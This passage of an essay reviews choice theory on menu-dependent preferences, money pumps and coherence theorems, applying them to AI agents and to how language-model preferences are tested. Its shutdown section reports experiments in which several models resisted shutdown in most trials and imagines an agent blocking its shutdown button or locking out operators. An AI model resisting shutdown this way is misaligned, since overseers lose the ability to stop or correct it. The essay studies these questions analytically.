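When B closes, the commuter switches from A to C, which violates α. If the commuter had overlooked B, closing it would have changed nothing. So the commuter considered B and chose A instead, which means A ranks above B. In general, x ranks above y if withdrawing y makes the chooser switch from x to something else.

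Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices fit the model exactly when these comparisons contain no cycle. To see why the absence of a cycle is enough, take any ranking that agrees with the comparisons, and suppose the chooser considers only the option it takes from each menu and everything ranked below that option. Anything it overlooks then ranks above its choice. If withdrawing an overlooked option changed the choice, the comparison rule would place that option below the original choice, which contradicts the ranking. So the choice stays the same, and so does the set of options considered.

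This argument works for every ranking that agrees with the comparisons. The commuter's choices reveal only that A is above B, so C could be first, second or last. If C is first, the commuter overlooks it whenever B is open. If C is last, the commuter overlooks A when only A and C are open.

In this model, a chooser who satisfies α reveals nothing about its preferences, because it never reverses and we can't rule out that it considers only the option it takes. Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2015), in *Completing Incomplete Revealed Preference under Limited Attention*, look for ways to fill such gaps, for example by using other methods of inferring preferences where these don't contradict the reversals. If we make the stronger assumption that the chooser considers at least two options on every menu, its choices from pairs reveal its whole ranking. But the commuter's choices from pairs form a cycle,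 so no ranking fits them under that assumption.

Reversals, when they occur, can correct a misleading impression. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket and ranks four products, from best to worst, as t, x, z and y. That aisle holds two products. The store puts y and z there whenever it has them, and adds t only if space remains after it has placed everything else. The boxes of x and y are too big to share an aisle.

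- With all four products in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and the shopper takes z.
- When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and the shopper takes x.
- When z sells out too, t moves in and the shopper takes t.

The first switch reveals that z ranks above y, and the second reveals that x ranks above z. So x ranks above y, even though the shopper never buys x when y is in stock and buys y when the store has only those two. An observer who inferred the ranking from that two-item choice would get it backwards.

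The model's weakness is that it can explain too many patterns of choice. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, consider patterns in which someone picks one option from every menu that can be formed from a given set. With three options, the model can explain every pattern. With four, it can explain 324 of 864, counting patterns that differ only in the options' names as one, while an ordinary ranking explains only one. Limited attention even fits the tea invitation, if the visitor always preferred staying home to tea but overlooked that option until the host mentioned cocaine. That explanation is not believable, so a good fit is weak evidence that limited attention caused the choices.

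### Shortlists

The commuter might instead consider every route but apply two criteria in a fixed order. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) describes a chooser who first eliminates any option that another available option beats on the first criterion, then picks the best remaining option on the second. Both criteria apply to every menu, unlike the multiple rankings in the last section.

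In their version of the commuter's problem, the first criterion is traffic and the second is length. Route B has less traffic than C, but the commuter can't compare A's traffic with that of either route. C is the shortest route, followed by A and then B. When all three are open, the commuter rules out C because B has less traffic, then takes A because it is shorter than B. When B closes, the commuter can no longer rule out C by traffic, and takes it because it is shorter than A. The two criteria reproduce all four choices in the table.

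For choosers who take one option from each menu, Manzini and Mariotti prove that a shortlist of this kind exists exactly when two conditions hold. One is γ. The other, which they call Weak WARP, weakens the weak axiom of revealed preference:

If the chooser takes x from {x, y} and from a larger menu that contains both, it never takes y from a menu in between.

A shortlist satisfies this condition because if x survives the first criterion on the large menu, it also survives on every smaller menu that contains it. The choice from the pair shows that x beats y on one of the criteria, so y cannot be chosen from any of those smaller menus.

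The conditions rule out an option that beats each of the others in pairs but loses when all of them are available. The other options can't eliminate it on either criterion, and adding more criteria doesn't help. In a simple decoy reversal, for example, the chooser takes x from {x, y} and from {x, decoy}, but y from all three. Shortlisting can't explain this reversal, but limited attention can if the chooser prefers y and notices it only when the decoy is there.

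Masatlioglu and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment by Erich Teppan and Alexander Felfernig, in which people shown a decoy for each of two options chose as if there were no decoys. If x wins without decoys, y wins when only its decoy is present, and x wins when both decoys are present, the choices violate Weak WARP, but limited attention is also consistent with them.

Where shortlisting does fit, it can reveal more about the ranking. Carpentiere and Petralia consider shortlists whose first criterion is transitive. Suppose withdrawing z makes the chooser switch from x to y. They prove that the second criterion must then rank y above x and x above z:

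- After the withdrawal, x and y are both on the shortlist and the chooser takes y, so y ranks above x.
- Before the withdrawal, z must have eliminated y. Nothing can have eliminated z, because by transitivity it would have eliminated y as well, even after z had gone.
- So x and z were both on the original shortlist, and the chooser took x.

For the commuter, this gives C, A, B as the ranking by length, whereas limited attention implied only that A was above B.

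Carpentiere and Petralia also show that such a shortlist produces the same choices, and the same ranking, as a chooser who ignores an option whenever one that is easier to consider is available. If a language model passes over an option in this way, a developer cannot tell from its choices alone whether it rejected the option on some criterion or never considered it.

### An AI that misreads the menu

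In the models so far, the chooser may miss options but never adds any. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) allows both. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature. The agent interprets "economics" more broadly than the user does and recommends an article from the *Annual Review of Political Science*. It may have picked the best paper by its own ranking, but from a larger set than the user meant.

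Kops and Tsakas represent the misreading by an *interpretation operator* I, which turns each menu S into the set I(S) that the AI actually chooses from. I(S) is never empty, but it can omit options that are on the menu and include options that are not. The AI recommends the highest-ranked option in I(S). The operator must be monotonic:

If S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T).

An AI may misunderstand both "economics" and "social science", but if economics is part of social science, the AI must also classify anything it calls economics as social science. Kops and Tsakas call this consistency the least that training should achieve.

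Now suppose the AI recommends y from a menu S and x from a larger menu T that contains all of S. Since y was in I(S), it is also in I(T), so the AI passed it over in favour of x. The AI therefore ranks x above y. The *No Shifted Cycles* condition requires these comparisons never to form a loop. In symbols, there must be no list of different options x₁, …, xₖ and menus Sᵢ ⊂ Tᵢ such that

c(Sᵢ) = xᵢ and c(Tᵢ) = xᵢ₊₁ for every i, with xₖ₊₁ = x₁.

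Kops and Tsakas prove that a ranking and a monotonic interpretation can explain the recommendations exactly when this condition holds. To show that the condition is sufficient, they define I(T) as the set of options that the AI recommends from T or from any smaller menu inside it. This I is monotonic, and the comparison rule ranks the recommendation from T above everything else in I(T).

They conclude that the AI's mistakes can then be traced to misreading rather than inconsistency, and that training it to interpret menus correctly could fix them. But the theorem shows only that misreading could have produced the recommendations. Limited attention or a shortlist might also explain them.

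Kops and Tsakas give an example with three options, x, y and z, in which the recommendations reveal only that x ranks above y. This happens when an AI recommends x whenever x is on the menu, and y otherwise. A user who ranks x first, y second and z third would agree with every recommendation from a menu of two or more options. Yet the AI might rank z first and never recommend it because it overlooks z on every menu. The user would discover the difference only if the AI began to read menus correctly.

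**A condition that reveals it.** The ranking becomes identifiable if the interpretation satisfies *double monotonicity*:

I(S) ⊆ I(T) if and only if S ⊆ T.

This requirement is very strong because each option added to a menu must add something to the AI's reading of it, so the AI must read a menu of k options as exactly k options. The only possible mistake is a fixed relabelling, in which the AI may always read A as B, for example, but never reads two different options as the same one. Offering the options one at a time reveals the relabelling, and the AI's recommendations from pairs then reveal the ranking.

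Kops and Tsakas state three conditions on recommendations that they say characterise this case:

- The recommendations from the three pairs among any three options are not all different.
- The AI gives different recommendations for different single options.
- If it recommends an option from a small menu and from a larger one that contains it, it also recommends that option from every menu in between.

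These three conditions are slightly too weak. An AI could satisfy them all by recommending each of x, y and z when that option is offered alone, but z from every larger menu. Yet its answers to single options imply that it reads {x, y} correctly, so it could not recommend z from that pair. The conditions would be strong enough if they also required each recommendation to match the AI's answer when offered one of the menu's options alone.

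**Recommendations that are not on the menu.** An AI that relabels the options can make perfectly consistent comparisons and still recommend something the user cannot have. In another example from Kops and Tsakas, the AI ranks x above y and y above z, but takes x for y, y for z, and z for x:

| Menu | AI's reading | Recommendation | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x} | {y} | y | No |
| {y} | {z} | z | No |
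| {z} | {x} | x | No |
| {x, y} | {y, z} | y | Yes |
| {y, z} | {x, z} | x | No |
| {x, z} | {x, y} | x | Yes |
| {x, y, z} | {x, y, z} | x | Yes |

The AI always ranks x first, but it chooses x from {x, y, z} and y from {x, y}. An observer who saw only these choices would record a violation of α.

In this model, a reversal can occur only if the AI recommends something off the menu in at least one case. Suppose the AI recommends each option when it is the only one on the menu. By monotonicity, its reading of any menu then includes every option on that menu. If it also never recommends anything off the menu, it always picks the highest-ranked option on the menu, so α holds. Kops and Tsakas similarly prove that choices satisfy the weak axiom if the interpretation is monotonic and stays within the menu.

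They report no experiments, and the monotonicity assumption could easily fail. If a longer list makes a language model miss an option it would have noticed on a short list, I(S) is not contained in I(T), and the comparison rule no longer works.

### When a decoy is evidence about value

A chooser can also read the menu correctly but be unsure how much each option is worth. Howes, Warren and colleagues argue that a decoy then provides useful evidence about those values (*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, 2016). In their model, the chooser makes a noisy calculation of each option's expected value and a noisy observation of which option is higher on each attribute. It then picks the option with the highest expected value given both.

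In one experiment, people chose between gambles. Gamble A offered an 83 percent chance of $12, and gamble B a 67 percent chance of $15. One decoy offered a 78 percent chance of $10, which is worse than A on both probability and payoff. Another offered a 62 percent chance of $13, which is worse than B on both. In about 20 percent of cases, people chose A when the first decoy was on the menu and B when the second was.

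A simplified calculation shows how the decoy can matter. Suppose the chooser can't multiply and sees only how the gambles rank on each attribute. Chances and prizes are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. With two gambles, the higher number on an attribute is 2/3 on average and the lower is 1/3. If each gamble is better on one attribute, each is worth 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 on average, and the chooser has no reason to prefer either.

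With three gambles, the highest, middle and lowest numbers average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4:

| Decoy | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 78% chance of $10 | 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 | 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 |
| 62% chance of $13 | 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |

A chooser who maximises expected value would take A with the first decoy and B with the second. Howes and colleagues show that the same switch occurs in their full model. They also show that a chooser who uses the order of the attributes earns more on average than one who relies on the noisy calculation alone.

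Howes and colleagues disagree with Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson, who argued in 1993 that people who respond to such context "perform unnecessary computations" and attend to irrelevant features of the situation. Howes and colleagues argue that the computations are useful to anyone whose estimates are noisy. The chooser wants money throughout, and the decoy changes only its estimate of which gamble pays more, much as frog's legs changed the customer's estimate of the steak.

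The customer couldn't have learned the quality of the steak by studying the menu harder, but the gambler has all the numbers. Anyone who can multiply them will find that A is worth $9.96 and B $10.05, whatever the decoy is. So the reversal is rational only for a chooser who can't easily make a better calculation.

It also matters where the decoy comes from. Its position is informative in the simplified calculation because the decoy is treated as a random gamble from the same range as the others. An experimenter who deliberately places a decoy just below A creates the same order whether A is good or bad. A chooser who doesn't know this and treats the order as evidence about A makes an excusable mistake, because the rule it applies is generally useful. The mistake is not excusable if the chooser knows that a seller picked the decoy to promote A.

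Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of expected value on attraction effect preference reversals*, point out that the mistake also hardly mattered in the classic experiments, because the options had roughly equal value. Howes and colleagues report that a larger difference in expected value weakens the attraction effect. The noise explanation predicts this, since even a rough calculation can detect a large difference. If a chooser works out both values correctly and still reverses its preference, noisy calculation can't be the reason.

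### Opposite rankings from the same reversal

Suppose a chooser takes x from {x, y, z} but y from {x, y}. The models that infer a ranking from choices disagree about what this means:

| Model | What the reversal implies | What the model forbids with three options |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | y is above x, if x is unacceptable from the pair | Strict cycles in pairs, and refusing an option from all three that is acceptable in both its pairs |
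| Limited attention | x is above z | No pattern of single choices |
| Shortlist with a transitive first criterion | y is above x, and x is above z | Rejecting an option from all three that wins both its pairs |
| Misread menu | x is above y | Any reversal, if the chooser always picks from the menu, including menus of one |

The last two models both fit all four of the commuter's choices, but they disagree about how A and C are ranked. Shortlisting puts C above A. Suppose instead that an AI agent made the same choices. Under the misread-menu model, it must rank A above C, because it took C from {A, C} and A from the larger menu. One ranking that works is A, then B, then C, provided the agent recommends C when A is the only route and recommends B and C correctly when each is alone.

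Offering route A by itself would distinguish between these two explanations. If the agent recommends A, this kind of misreading can't explain the reversal. If it recommends C, a shortlist can't explain the reversal, because a shortlist contains only options from the menu. Experimenters seldom have a reason to offer only one option, since the answer seems obvious.

The shortlist is harder to distinguish from limited attention. The table already covers every menu of two or three routes, and limited attention is consistent with the shortlist's ranking of C, A, B and with two other rankings. More choices among these three routes wouldn't help, so an observer would need new options or direct evidence of what the commuter considered.

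The underlying dispute is over whether extra options draw attention to others or crowd them out. *When more is less* (Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2017) assumes crowding, meaning that a chooser who notices an option on a large menu would also notice it on any smaller menu that contains it. A chooser who took x from three options but y from the pair must therefore have noticed x in the pair and preferred y. Under that assumption, the choice from the smaller menu is the better guide to the chooser's ranking, whereas in Kops and Tsakas's model the choice from the larger menu is the better guide.

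## Whether a coherent agent must ignore the menu

Limited attention or a misread menu might explain why a chooser reverses its choice when the menu changes, but knowing the cause doesn't settle whether the reversal harms the chooser. Many philosophers and economists have argued that such reversals can be harmful, because other people can exploit the inconsistency to take the chooser's money. If they are right, a capable AI agent would have a reason to stop responding to irrelevant options, and developers could expect advanced systems to choose by a fixed ranking.

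### Trading in a circle

An agent takes x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. It starts with y, and a trader makes it a series of offers:

1. Only x and y are available. The agent pays $1 to swap y for x.
2. The trader adds z. The agent pays $1 to swap x for y.
3. The trader withdraws z. The agent has y again and is $2 poorer.

Fifty rounds cost the agent $100. The trader never has to hand over z, because the agent never picks it. Philosophers call such a scheme a *money pump*.

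For the scheme to work, the agent must violate contraction consistency (Property α) and care enough about each swap to pay for it, and the payment must not change its choice. That last condition can't be taken for granted with a menu-dependent agent, because "x with $1 less" is a new option. The trader must also be able to add and withdraw z at will, and the agent must respond only to the current menu. An agent that remembers z and still counts it as an alternative would keep y after the first round.

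Foresight stops the pump too. If the agent knows which trades it will be offered, it can see that buying x will lead it to buy y back. Its choice in step 1 is then between keeping y and ending up with y and $2 less, so it keeps y. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts this objection to the usual pump against cyclic preferences. He holds that a pump shows irrationality only if the agent knows the whole sequence in advance, since anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more.

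### A pump that survives foresight

Gustafsson's solution is to ask for the payment first. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and already has A. The trader will make three offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Keep A, for a small fee.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is then a choice between getting B and paying a small fee to keep A. If the fee is small enough, the agent pays it, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson describes a longer series of offers in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

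His target is cyclic preferences, but a similar scheme works against a menu-dependent agent whose choices from pairs contain no cycle. The agent starts with y and knows all of the following:

- Today z is available. The agent can pay $1 to leave with y, take z, or wait.
- Tomorrow z will be gone. If the agent has waited, it can keep y or swap it for x at no charge.

The agent would take x tomorrow, so if it waits today, it will end up with x. But with z on the menu, the agent chooses y over x. If having y instead of x is worth more than $1 to the agent, it pays the $1 to keep y, even though it could have kept y for free by waiting and refusing the swap.

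The agent might try to avoid the money pump by resolving today to keep y tomorrow. Philosophers call this strategy resolute choice. Gustafsson examines six versions of it and finds none of them a good answer to money pumps. If the agent keeps y while preferring x, it acts against its own preference. If it changes its preference to fit the plan, it avoids the pump only by giving up the preferences that made the pump possible. The agent could instead value sticking to the plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson asks why an old plan should matter once the reasons for it are gone.

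Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. An agent that still counted z after the trader withdrew it would keep y and pay nothing, but it would violate this principle. Gustafsson would say that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. That view is reasonable, but it is hard to use against someone who already thinks that unchosen options can matter. If z can affect the comparison of x and y while it is available, it isn't obvious why it must stop doing so once it is withdrawn.

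Without such a principle, avoiding money pumps requires very little consistency. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) shows that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Cubitt and Sugden need further conditions to derive choices that fit a single ranking.

### When z matters to the agent

Both schemes fail if the agent learns something from seeing z on the menu. The restaurant customer ordered steak because seeing frog's legs on the menu made him trust the kitchen. If the waiter then says the frog's legs have run out, he still trusts the kitchen and keeps the steak. A trader could charge him for the first switch but couldn't start a second round.

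They can also fail if z changes what an option is worth. To the polite guest, taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two, so a trader who removes the second apple after the guest has taken the first has not returned the guest to his original position. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies a related case, in which an agent's utility depends on both what it gets and what its other actions would have brought about. An observer who records only what the agent gets may find violations of α.

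This defence needs a limit, since redescribing the options can excuse any choice. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He applies this rule to a cycle of preferences like Maurice's, among home, Rome and mountaineering. He argues that the traveller may care about cowardice but not about the list of alternatives as such. The trader can then offer "staying home without being a coward" as a separate outcome, and if the traveller's preferences still form a cycle, the money pump works.

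We could test an AI agent with the circular trades by telling it every offer in advance and then running several rounds. If it keeps paying after the first round, new information from z cannot be the reason, but the agent may still be following a norm, or it may be bad at planning.

### Whether coherence theorems exist

A strategy is *dominated* if the agent could have followed another that would leave it better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none. Paying for something it could have kept for free is an example. An *expected-utility maximiser* gives each outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Such an agent has one ranking of its options, so it satisfies α.

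Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI safety argue that any agent that avoids dominated strategies will look like an expected-utility maximiser, and that sufficiently advanced AI will avoid such strategies. Many add that such an agent would probably seek resources and resist being shut down. They often cite "coherence theorems" in support.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem proves this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It doesn't cover dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with inconsistent probabilities will accept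 bets that are sure to lose, constrain beliefs, not preferences.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms describe a single preference relation between pairs of lotteries, so they already assume that the other options on the menu don't matter. They therefore can't be used to show that an agent must ignore those options.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. The agent that prefers A to A-minus but hasn't ranked B against either might swap A for B and then B for A-minus, ending up with something worse than it had. But its preferences don't force it to make either swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything the agent considers worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent would then refuse A-minus after giving up A for B.

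He argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it plans ahead. Suppose the policy rules out B because the agent turned down a better option, X, and leaves only C. If the agent preferred B to C, then C would also be worse than X. An agent that plans ahead would not have given up X to choose between two worse options.

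Under this policy, the agent's choice between A-minus and B depends on an option it can no longer have. It accepts either if nothing else has been on offer, but only B if it has turned down A. This is the same pattern as its failure of expansion consistency (Property β), except that A was available earlier rather than now.

Gustafsson offers a scheme that seems to force such an agent to pay. The agent starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

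1. A with $1 less.
2. A with $2 less.
3. B.
4. B with $1 less.

Assume these losses are too small to make the agent prefer any version of A to any version of B, or the reverse. At the last offer, the agent might keep A or accept a worse version of B. Refusing the third offer, which is B, therefore risks getting the worse version and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so it would accept. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between A with $2 less and B, and might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2 instead of $1 and can't lead to anything the agent prefers, so a cautious agent pays the $1.

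Thornley's policy blocks this scheme. An agent that has refused to lose $1 will not accept losing $2, and one that has refused B will not accept a worse version of B. The agent can therefore refuse the first offer without risk of ending up worse off. Gustafsson recognises that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans, but he denies that it does. At the last offer the agent does not prefer A to the worse version of B, so he sees nothing irrational in accepting.

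His objection is weaker as a prediction about AI. Even if rationality permits an agent to accept the last offer, a trained agent may reliably refuse it. Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences needs only one possible situation in which an agent would pay and get nothing in return. He says it doesn't aim to show that avoiding cycles is useful or that having them is likely to do harm. Training, by contrast, can only penalise losses that actually occur.

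Other critics answered that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. A more modest result is easy to prove. Suppose an agent has a price for moving between any two situations, and no round trip costs it money. If it would pay $2 to move from x to y and $3 to move from y to z, it must demand at least $5 to move from z back to x. Its preferences therefore cannot form a cycle. Thornley accepted that this is a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The theorem also assumes that each price depends only on the two situations, so it too takes menu independence for granted.

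The critics also said that brief summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions, and that people had already questioned whether an AI must have goals at all. Both sides eventually agreed that coherence results alone don't establish that AI will be dangerous. An advanced agent might well lose any menu dependence that regularly costs it money, but that would depend on its training and environment, and no theorem here proves it.

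### Menu independence in the shutdown theorems

Thornley has also proved theorems about when an agent will interfere with its own shutdown. Thorstad (2026) sets out the main one in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent faces a button that shuts it down, and it can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. According to the theorem, if the agent prefers what it expects when nobody presses the button to what it expects when somebody does, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one.

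Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4:

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 9.4 |
| Leave alone | 50% | 7.0 |
| Press | 90% | 4.6 |

The theorem has six premises, and it doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The first premise is menu independence, which means that if the agent considers X at least as good as Y on one menu, it must do so on every menu that contains both. The agent must also have transitive preferences, prefer a higher chance of the better result, consider two lotteries equally good if they differ only in parts that are themselves equally good, and plan by reasoning backwards. Finally, it must not care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences.

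Menu independence lets the argument move from a preference between two prospects, staying on and shutting down, to a choice among three actions. Thorstad notes that Sen and others reject this premise, but he instead challenges the premise that the agent doesn't care about interfering.

Thorstad's main point is that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong. In the example, suppose a request convinces the agent that staying on carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Staying on is then worth −0.1 (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000), and the agent prefers to shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes may also object to defying a request, whatever the consequences. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

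Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models that continuing with a series of maths problems would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When a user prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Clear requests evidently matter a great deal, though not equally for every model. None of the tasks involved serious harm, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to a request to stop something catastrophic.

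*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also makes the agent's preference depend on a person's instruction. Obeying a shutdown instruction takes absolute priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. The preference need not depend on which other actions are available.

If we drop menu independence instead, the proof no longer works. The agent might prefer staying on to shutting down when those are the only two options, yet never interfere with the button even when it can, like the guest who wants the apple but leaves it.

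Menu dependence can also lead an agent to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent leaves its shutdown button alone when its only other option is to block it. A developer then gives it permissions that also let it lock out its operators. Blocking the button is now the moderate option, and the agent might choose it, as shoppers choose the middle of three jackets. Without menu independence, we can't conclude that the agent will resist shutdown, or assume that good behaviour on a tested menu will carry over to a larger one.

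### Agents that do not rank short runs against long ones

Thornley's own proposal keeps menu independence and gives up completeness. He suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it shuts down. Such an agent prefers three coins to one when both trajectories last two steps, and five coins to four when both last five steps. But it has no preference between any two-step trajectory and any five-step trajectory. If pressing the button only shortens the trajectory, the agent doesn't prefer staying on to shutting down, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will interfere with the button.

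According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. The researchers scored each agent on two measures:

- *Neutrality* is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each available length.
- *Usefulness* compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

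The agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up many coins. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The neutral agent still has a perfect usefulness score, because it does as well as possible at each length. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the loss of coins. It is hard to avoid entirely, since an agent that always extends its run when this brings more coins has the kind of motive the training is meant to remove.

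The proposal also affects how we should interpret a test of coherence. Suppose a trained agent chooses at random between lengths but always takes the better of two runs of the same length:

| Menu | Short run, 3 coins | Short run, 1 coin | Long run, 4 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short runs | 100% | 0% | |
| Better short run and long run | 50% | | 50% |
| Worse short run and long run | | 50% | 50% |
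| All three | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The better short run, the worse short run and the long run correspond to A, A-minus and B, so the choices violate β. They also violate Luce's choice axiom, because the odds of choosing the worse short run over the long run change from even to zero. However, they satisfy α and regularity.

A developer who scored the agent by how well a single utility scale fits its choices would give it a lower score. Both short runs would need the same utility as the long one, and therefore as each other, but the agent always prefers three coins to one. Benavoli and colleagues prove a similar result about people. If researchers make someone choose between answers she can't compare, she may choose differently the next time, and an AI learning from her choices will underestimate how rational she is.

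Training the agent to get a perfect score could do harm. For its preferences to fit a single scale while it still prefers three coins to one, the agent would have to start preferring some long runs to some short ones, or the reverse. Thornley's theorem could then apply to it again.

A failure of β does not by itself show that an agent has this safety feature, since an agent that overlooks small differences can produce the same table. A developer would also need to check that the agent reliably notices one extra coin when two runs are the same length, and that even large differences in coins don't determine its choice when the runs differ in length.

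## What pairwise and budget tests of AI preferences leave untested

Much of the evidence about what language models prefer comes from questions with two options. These questions cannot reveal a violation of contraction consistency (Property α), because the only smaller menus inside {x, y} are {x} and {y}, and a model that has to pick something has no alternative there. They can't reveal violations of the other menu conditions either. Properties β and γ only restrict choices from menus of three or more options, Luce's choice axiom applies only when two different menus both contain x and y, and regularity only requires the model to pick x from {x} at least as often as from {x, y}.

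Pairwise tests can reveal cycles, but a model whose pairwise choices contain no cycles can still choose any option from larger menus. Suppose a model picks one option from each menu, and its choices from all ten pairs of five options fit a single ranking. The five options also form ten menus of three, five of four and one of five. The ten pairwise choices are compatible with over 300 million patterns of choice from these larger menus (3¹⁰ × 4⁵ × 5), only one of which satisfies α.

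Buchanan and Foster found violations of Luce's choice axiom among twelve models that were at or near perfect on transitivity, which is a mild version of this gap.

### Utilities fitted to pairs

In the best-known pairwise study, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, favouring pairs where the preference looked close.

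They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's utility is an independent draw from a normal distribution. If outcome x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which gives 0.5 when the means are equal.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent for a model that chose at random between each pair. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and that some of the values are disturbing. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

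A Thurstonian model also predicts choices from larger menus, and those predictions satisfy regularity because it is a random utility model. But data from pairs cannot test these predictions. Mazeika and colleagues checked that the utilities stayed stable across languages, typing errors, question wordings, option labels and long software logs placed before the question, but every version still had two options.

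Among these tests, the closest to a choice from a larger menu were open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time. Their failure to name it every time isn't evidence of menu dependence. A chooser that follows Luce's axiom and picks its favourite 80 percent of the time against each of nine equal rivals would pick it only 31 percent of the time (4/13) from all ten. A model may also fail to think of every painting.

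The forced choice hides gaps in a model's preferences too. When two outcomes were close, some models picked option A whichever outcome was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and averaging over both orders improved the fit. But a model that hadn't ranked the two outcomes might do the same.

A good fit also doesn't show that a model will work for the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven newer models and predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to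 try hard produced the preferred version 76.8 percent of the time, so they could have done better work.

### Value ladders

The test for incomplete preferences described earlier adds a small bonus to one option. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) use a graded version in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step "value ladder". MINT, the lab that ran the study, gives an example in its summary, also titled *Incoherent Values?*. The original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes, the lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is a happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

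The researchers compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives. They asked each question twenty times, ten with the options in each order. If a model values the better versions more, its probability of choosing the ladder option over a fixed alternative should never fall as the option improves. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving an alligator from death, the probability fell twice.

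| Model | Picks the better step within a ladder | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Average of all 16 configurations | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

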